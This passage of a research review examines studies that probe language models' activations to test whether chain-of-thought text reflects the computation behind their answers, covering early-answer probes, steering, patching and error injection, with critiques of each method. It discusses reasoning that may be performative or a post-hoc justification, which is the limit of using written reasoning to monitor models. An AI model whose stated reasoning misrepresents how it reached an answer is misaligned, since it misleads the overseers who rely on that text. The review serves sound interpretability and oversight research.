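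$$a_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{t} e^{q \cdot h_j}}, \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(W \sum_{i=1}^{t} a_i h_i + b\Big),$$

where training sets $q$, $W$ and $b$, and the softmax turns four scores into four probabilities. The researchers trained it on chains cut off at random points, with the model's own final answer as the label, whether or not that answer was correct. On new MMLU questions, its accuracy for R1 averaged 88.0% over all positions.

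Another prediction came from forced answering, in which the researchers cut the chain off, made the model give a letter immediately, and recorded the probabilities of the four options. The last prediction came from a monitor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was given the question and the chain so far. The researchers told it not to solve the question and to answer "N/A" unless the text leaned towards an option.

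As a control, they trained an attention probe on random letters, and it scored 28.2%, which is chance. They conclude that the real probe reads out the answer rather than working it out itself. But the control doesn't test this, because it has the same flaw as shuffling the labels for every sentence, covered in the discussion of control tasks. A better argument for their conclusion is that the probe was trained on fewer than 5,000 questions from 57 subjects, far too few to learn the facts it would need.

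### Recall questions and harder questions

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were already accurate at the start of the chain, while the monitor could identify an answer only later. On GPQA, the probe and the forced answers started much lower, and the accuracy of all three methods rose gradually. Boppana and colleagues summarise the pattern with a performativity rate, the average difference between how fast the probe's accuracy rises along the chain and how fast the monitor's does. They also computed it with forced answers in place of the probe:

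| Model and dataset | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A rate near 0 means that the activations and the text became more informative at the same pace. On one MMLU question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe gave option B a probability of over 90% before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction stayed the same. On another question about a line of Python code, the probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2. Its prediction switched when the model wrote that the question was about Python 3.

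Boppana and colleagues call chains like the first one performative, because the text reads like deliberation although the model is internally confident. This is a strong word for what they measured. The prompt told R1 to analyse the question step by step, so R1 was following instructions when it went through the options. The monitor was also bound to start low, because its instructions require "N/A" when there is no text yet. Even a completely open chain would need a few sentences to state the favoured answer. The same monitor lagged much further behind on MMLU than on GPQA, which is a more informative result.

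Part of that difference could come from the probe, because the researchers trained it on MMLU and applied it to GPQA unchanged. On GPQA, its average accuracy was 67.8% for R1 and 50.7% for GPT-OSS. But forced answers, which need no training, show the same pattern. Early answers also occurred on hard questions. At the start of R1's chains on GPQA, either the probe or the forced answer was right about 60% of the time.

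Probes also decoded the early answers less accurately in smaller models. In four smaller models trained on R1's outputs, average probe accuracy on MMLU ranged from 55% with 1.5 billion parameters to 73% with 32 billion. This fits the idea that a model with more stored knowledge relies less on the written reasoning.

### Backtracking

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me reconsider". These words would be misleading if the model's answer was already fixed. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark every step where the text backtracked, reconsidered or reached a sudden realisation. They then picked out the steady chains, in which the probe gave one answer at least 90% probability throughout. On MMLU, 215 of R1's 522 chains were steady.

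In R1's steady chains, 2.0% of steps were marked, compared with 4.5% in its other chains. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 5.3% and 9.6%. The paper's abstract claims that such steps occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction. That is too strong, because R1's overall rate was 3.8%, so its steady chains must have made up about 28% of all steps and contained about 15% of the marked ones. Difficult questions could also produce both more hesitant wording and less confident probe predictions without any direct link between the two.

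If reconsiderations were directly linked to changes in the model's answer, the two should occur close together. The researchers looked for shifts of at least 20% in the leading answer's probability from one step to the next. For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were twice as likely in the ten steps after a shift as in stretches without one. This didn't hold on GPQA, where GPT-OSS's reconsiderations were less likely after a shift. Changing the window size or the threshold also changed the results substantially. A phrase like "let me reconsider" is therefore some evidence that a question is hard for the model, but weak evidence that its answer is changing at that moment.

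### Stopping early

If the answer is settled early, the rest of the chain should be unnecessary. Boppana and colleagues tested this by ending R1's chain once the probe's confidence passed a threshold and taking the probe's prediction as the answer. On MMLU, a threshold of 95% kept 97% of the original accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA, a threshold of 80% also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved 50%. (The abstract gives savings of up to 80% and 30%, without the thresholds.)

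This shows that much of the text after the threshold rarely changes the answer. That text is still useful for checking the answer, even if checking seldom finds a mistake. In the Python example, the probe reached 90% confidence in the wrong option before the text corrected the mistake, so a 90% threshold would have stopped the chain too soon.

### Probes before the first step

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, probed five smaller Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models before the models had written anything. The models had 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and were trained to follow instructions but not specifically to reason at length. The prompts ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the residual stream at the colon. They grouped 500 training questions by whether the model went on to answer yes or no, computed the difference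 between the two groups' mean activations, and tested that direction on 500 other questions. They also randomised which answer was option A, so the probe couldn't succeed by predicting a letter.

The four tasks were to spot anachronisms, to check conclusions about the order of objects, to judge whether an action is socially acceptable, and to judge whether a sentence about sports is plausible. The table gives the lowest and highest values among the five models, with the change in accuracy in percentage points:

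| Task | Probe AUROC | Change in accuracy from written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 | −10.4 to +11.8 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 to 0.878 | −0.2 to +24.2 |
| Social judgement | 0.993 to 0.998 | −1.4 to +2.6 |
| Sports | 0.808 to 0.961 | +7.4 to +11.2 |

The probes did worst on logical deduction, where written reasoning helped most on average, and Cox and colleagues infer from this that the models work out these answers while writing out their reasoning. But when the models are compared on that task alone, the probes did better where written reasoning helped more. Gemma 2 9B gained the most and had the highest AUROC, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest.

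Qwen2.5 7B answered 75.2% of the anachronism questions correctly without written reasoning and 87.0% with it, so its answers to some questions must have differed. The prompt without written reasoning used the same worked examples with their reasoning removed, which may explain part of the difference in accuracy. When the model did write out its reasoning, the probe predicted its final answers almost perfectly before the reasoning began, so an answer can apparently be predictable at that point even if the model wouldn't have given it without reasoning. The near-perfect score also means that the probe predicted the model's mistakes, which a detector of real anachronisms couldn't have done.

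### Steering the early answer

To test whether the models use these directions, Cox and colleagues added them to the activations at every token the model generated. This often flipped answers from right to wrong, and in every combination of model and task it did so more often than adding random perpendicular directions of the same length. With the random directions, the flip rate levelled off at around 50%. This would be expected if strong steering makes a model guess, since a guess on a yes-or-no question differs from the original answer half the time.

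GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, then judged the reasoning behind the flipped answers. Cox and colleagues had predicted two kinds of failure. In confabulation, a false premise in the text supports the wrong answer. For example, one steered model wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which would make it plausible that he shot a free throw. In non-entailment, the premises are true but the answer doesn't follow from them. One model correctly worked out that a sports car was older than both a jeep and a wagon, but then accepted the statement that the sports car was the newest.

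The most common failure combined the two, with false premises and an answer that didn't follow from them. A random sample of 200 judgements included 108 of these mixed failures, 47 confabulations and 40 non-entailments. Mixed failures became more common as the steering got stronger, which suggests general disruption. The judge was somewhat inconsistent, giving 81.5% of the sample the same label when it judged the cases again.

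Cox and colleagues argue that confabulation shows a model justifying an answer it already has, and that non-entailment shows an answer that doesn't depend on the text. Each failure also has another explanation. In the confabulation about Messi, steering could have changed what the model wrote, and the answer could then have followed from that text. In the cases of non-entailment, the steering also acted on the answer tokens, so it could have pushed the model towards "yes" directly. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this second possibility. Stopping the steering just before the final sentence would test it.

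They also don't claim that the direction stands for "my answer is yes". When they converted the directions into words, they found general concepts such as "impossible" for anachronisms. The probe may therefore detect how plausible a statement is to the model. The sports task is about plausibility, so the probe would predict the answer well even if the model had made no decision yet.

Two further tests changed the written reasoning instead of the activations. For each model and task, the researchers took 50 correct responses and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations, at most 20% of the answers changed. When they substituted misleading reasoning, 52% to 78% of the answers on anachronisms changed, even though the probes were almost perfect on this task. So written reasoning can change an answer that was already present before the reasoning began.

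The results may not carry over to models trained to reason. In GPT-OSS 20B, the AUROC was considerably lower on every task except anachronisms, and steering had almost no effect on any task.

### What an early answer leaves open

Even if a probe can decode the answer before the written reasoning starts, the model may have reasoned silently to reach it. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, got from Dallas to Austin through features for Texas without writing down the intermediate step. Forcing the model to answer at a given point shows that it can produce the answer then, but it may have worked the answer out only when forced to.

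Decoding the answer early doesn't show that the written reasoning is unnecessary either. If a model always writes its most likely next token, the prompt determines every word of the reasoning and the final answer. A powerful enough probe could then predict the answer from the prompt alone, even if the model needed every written step to reach it. Early decoding is therefore informative only because the probes are simple.

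A probe's success in predicting a model's answers also doesn't show that the model has reasoned. Suppose half of the questions contain the word "always", and a model answers "no" to 90% of these and "yes" to 90% of the others. A probe that detects only this word would predict the model's answers with 90% accuracy. Something similar could happen with the social questions, since one of them was about "keeping things clean", and that wording alone suggests the answer. A classifier that uses only the words of the question would show how much of a probe's score comes from such cues.

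One could also reverse both relations in the example with Ann, Ben and Cal, which changes the right answer from yes to no but keeps nearly all the words. If a probe's prediction also changed from yes to no before the written reasoning began, that would be better evidence of silent reasoning.

### Sums before and during the chain

Arithmetic makes it possible to probe for intermediate results as well as answers. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, used problems such as "A=1+B, B=2+3, A=?". The models wrote out a chain that first finds B=5 and then A=6. The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each variable, token and layer on 10,000 problems and tested it on 2,000 others. The table gives the best accuracy for Qwen2.5 7B before and during the chain:

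| Variable | Additions or subtractions needed | Before the chain | During the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| B in the problem above | 1 | 99.7% | 100% |
| A in the problem above | 2 | 54.7% | 100% |
| A in a longer problem | 3 | 25.1% | 100% |

The model had apparently worked out B before writing anything, but not A. Reversing the order of the two equations gave the same pattern, so the difference came from the number of operations and not the position in the prompt. All the values are single digits, so if A is 7 plus something, it can only be 7, 8 or 9, and a probe can do quite well by guessing among the remaining options. The 54.7% therefore doesn't mean that the model had solved half of the problems.

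The probes were probably not doing the addition themselves, since finding A takes only one more operation and they failed at that. Results were similar in the other models. In eight of the nine reported, probes could decode B with over 90% accuracy before the chain, while accuracy for A never exceeded 73%. The models also computed values they didn't need. When a problem contained an irrelevant third equation, probes could decode its result with 99.1% accuracy before the chain, but only 34.5% after it began.

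Kudo and colleagues then used activation patching on Qwen2.5 7B. They copied activations from the end of the equation for B in one problem into another problem that differed only in the equation's last number. In all 2,000 tests, the final answer changed to the first problem's answer. Copying activations from the tokens after the equation, where the probes had done badly, never changed the final answer.

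This shows that the model used some information at that point, but not that it used the sum. If the last number is 3 in one problem and 4 in the other, the copied activations could contain either the 3 or the sum 2+3. Copying from a problem with B=4+3 into one with B=2+4 would distinguish these possibilities. The model should continue with B=7 if the activations contain the sum and B=5 if they contain the 3.

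In another test, they patched the activations again but made the model read a chain written for the unpatched problem. For example, the activations pointed to B=5 while the text had B=6. The final answer followed the text in all 2,000 cases, so the early result affected the answer by influencing what the model wrote. In this task, the written steps meet the main parts of the working definition of reasoning, since they contain intermediate results and the answer depends on them.

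### Moving the chain's activations into a direct answer

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, tested whether a single activation from a chain of thought contains enough information to solve the problem. They ran Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 25 tasks, once with step-by-step reasoning and once with an instruction to give only the answer. For each token in the chain, they copied the residual stream at a late layer into the last token of the answer-only prompt. If the model then answered correctly, they labelled the copied state as recovering.

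On average, 17% of the states were recovering in Llama and 28% in Qwen. Without any patching, Llama answered the direct prompt correctly 46% of the time and Qwen 52%, so copying in a typical state lowered accuracy. On Qwen's six tasks with two possible answers, 46% of the states were recovering, which is about what guessing would give. A recovering state may also have simply preserved an answer the model would have got right anyway.

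The best evidence comes from multi-step arithmetic problems, because Llama answered only 0.4% of them correctly without a chain. When patched into the model, 11% of the states from its chains led to the right result, so something in these states must have helped. It was not necessarily the answer, because the patched model could generate up to 400 tokens and might have written out the calculation. Earlier states in a chain also recovered the answer more often than later ones, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the chain gradually built up the answer.

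Mehrafarin and Konstas also constructed a direction for each question by averaging its recovering states and subtracting half the average of the others. Before the model generated anything, they rotated the direct prompt's last state to point along this direction:

| Condition | Llama, accuracy | Qwen, accuracy | Tokens generated, Llama / Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 52% | 1 / 1 |
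| Written reasoning | 69% | 77% | 197 / 245 |
| Each question's own direction | 85% | 86% | 19 / 19 |
| One direction per task | 46% | 50% | 8 / 15 |

They conclude that the chain isn't the shortest route to the right answer. But they needed both the chain and the answer key to find the shorter one, because they classified the states by whether each led to the correct answer. The comparison with written reasoning is therefore unfair, since the model had no answer key when it wrote its chains. A direction averaged over a whole task didn't help, and neither did a regression model trained to predict the direction from the direct prompt alone.

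One could check how much the answer key contributes by using the states that led to a chosen wrong answer to build directions towards it. If these worked as well as directions towards the correct answer, the method could steer the model to any answer that its states can produce. Much worse results would mean that the correct answer differs from wrong ones in some way that affects steering.

### Damaging the written steps

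A more direct test of the chain is to introduce an error and see what happens to the answer. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this at different steps. They measured the model's margin, which is the score of the correct answer's token minus the highest score of any other token, divided by the typical spread of the model's scores. Their measure, NLDD, is the percentage of the margin that the error removes:

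$$\mathrm{NLDD} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupt}}}{|\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}}|} \times 100,$$

where LD is the margin. If an error lowers the margin from 4 to 1, the NLDD is 75. If it raises the margin to 6, the NLDD is −50.

On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B both scored above 96, meaning that an error in the chain removed nearly all of their margin for the correct answer. On the logic problems of ProntoQA, Llama scored 84.3 and DeepSeek-Coder 20.6. Gemma 2 9B got 99% of the ProntoQA problems right but scored −52.5, because its margin for the correct answer grew when the chain contained an error.

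Ye and colleagues interpret Gemma's written reasoning as a justification after the fact. Gemma may not have needed it, but the problem's premises were presumably still in the prompt, so the model could have done the deduction without writing it out. Unneeded written reasoning, like an early answer, is therefore not evidence that the model didn't reason.

The effect of an error also depended on its position in the chain. It was largest 70% to 85% of the way through, for example at step 5 of 6 on GSM8K, and then fell sharply. Ye and colleagues call this peak the reasoning horizon and conclude that later steps contribute little or nothing to the answer.

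A simpler explanation is possible because the researchers also deleted every step after the error. An error in step 5 of 6 leaves a nearly complete argument for a particular wrong answer, while an error in step 2 leaves an unfinished argument that doesn't point strongly to any answer. The effect could therefore peak late even if all the steps mattered equally. It could fall at the end because the earlier steps already contain the result. Testing the error and the deletion separately would show how much each contributes.

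In the same study, a probe could decode the number of open brackets from Gemma's activations with 82% accuracy on a bracket-matching task, but the model got none of the problems right. The probe's labels came from the written steps, however, so it may only have detected what had just been written.

### Probes for correctness

Correctness probes predict whether a model's answer is right, so they would be more useful for catching bad reasoning than answer probes, which predict what the answer will be. Cox and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, who trained a small neural network to classify the intermediate answers in a chain of reasoning as correct or incorrect, and stopped the chain when the network classified one as correct.

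As with solutions to MATH problems, such a probe may detect only that a question is easy, unless researchers compare correct and incorrect attempts at the same question.

Mehrafarin and Konstas's probes for recovering states may partly detect how difficult a question is. On questions the probes hadn't seen, they separated recovering states from the others with an average AUROC of 0.84 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen. To check whether the probes only detected a state's position in the chain, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained new probes, which scored only 0.55 and 0.53. But this shuffling mixes states from different questions, which also removes any link between the labels and difficulty, so the control rules out position but not difficulty. Calculating the AUROC separately within each chain would rule out both.

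The probes' average AUROC fell to 0.66 in Llama and 0.63 in Qwen on tasks they weren't trained on. It was slightly higher, at 0.71 and 0.67, when the training and test tasks were of the same type, such as two logic tasks. In Llama, probes trained on arithmetic scored only 0.55 to 0.60 on other types of task. Some of what the probes detect is therefore common to many tasks, but most of their accuracy depends on the task they were trained on. A probe trained on mathematics would be a poor test of whether a legal or moral argument is sound.

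Trajectory scores avoid the need for training altogether. Ye and colleagues used one called the trajectory alignment score, which compares the straight-line distance between a chain's first and last activations with the length of the path between them:

$$\mathrm{TAS} = \frac{\lVert h_T - h_0 \rVert}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - h_{t-1} \rVert}.$$

A straight path scores 1, and a path from $(0,0)$ through $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$ scores $\sqrt{2}/2$, or about 0.71. In Llama the score fell steadily along the chain, while in Gemma and DeepSeek-Coder it hardly changed. Ye and colleagues connect Gemma's flat score with its insensitivity to errors on ProntoQA. But DeepSeek-Coder's score was also flat, even though errors on GSM8K removed almost all of the model's margin.

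A chain can also score lower just because it is longer. If every step has the same size and a random direction, the distance from the start of the path to its end grows only with the square root of the number of steps. The score is then about 0.1 after 100 tokens and 0.05 after 400, regardless of the text's content. The formula doesn't account for whether a step is correct, so a difference in score between good and bad chains would mean little unless they had the same length and answered the same questions.
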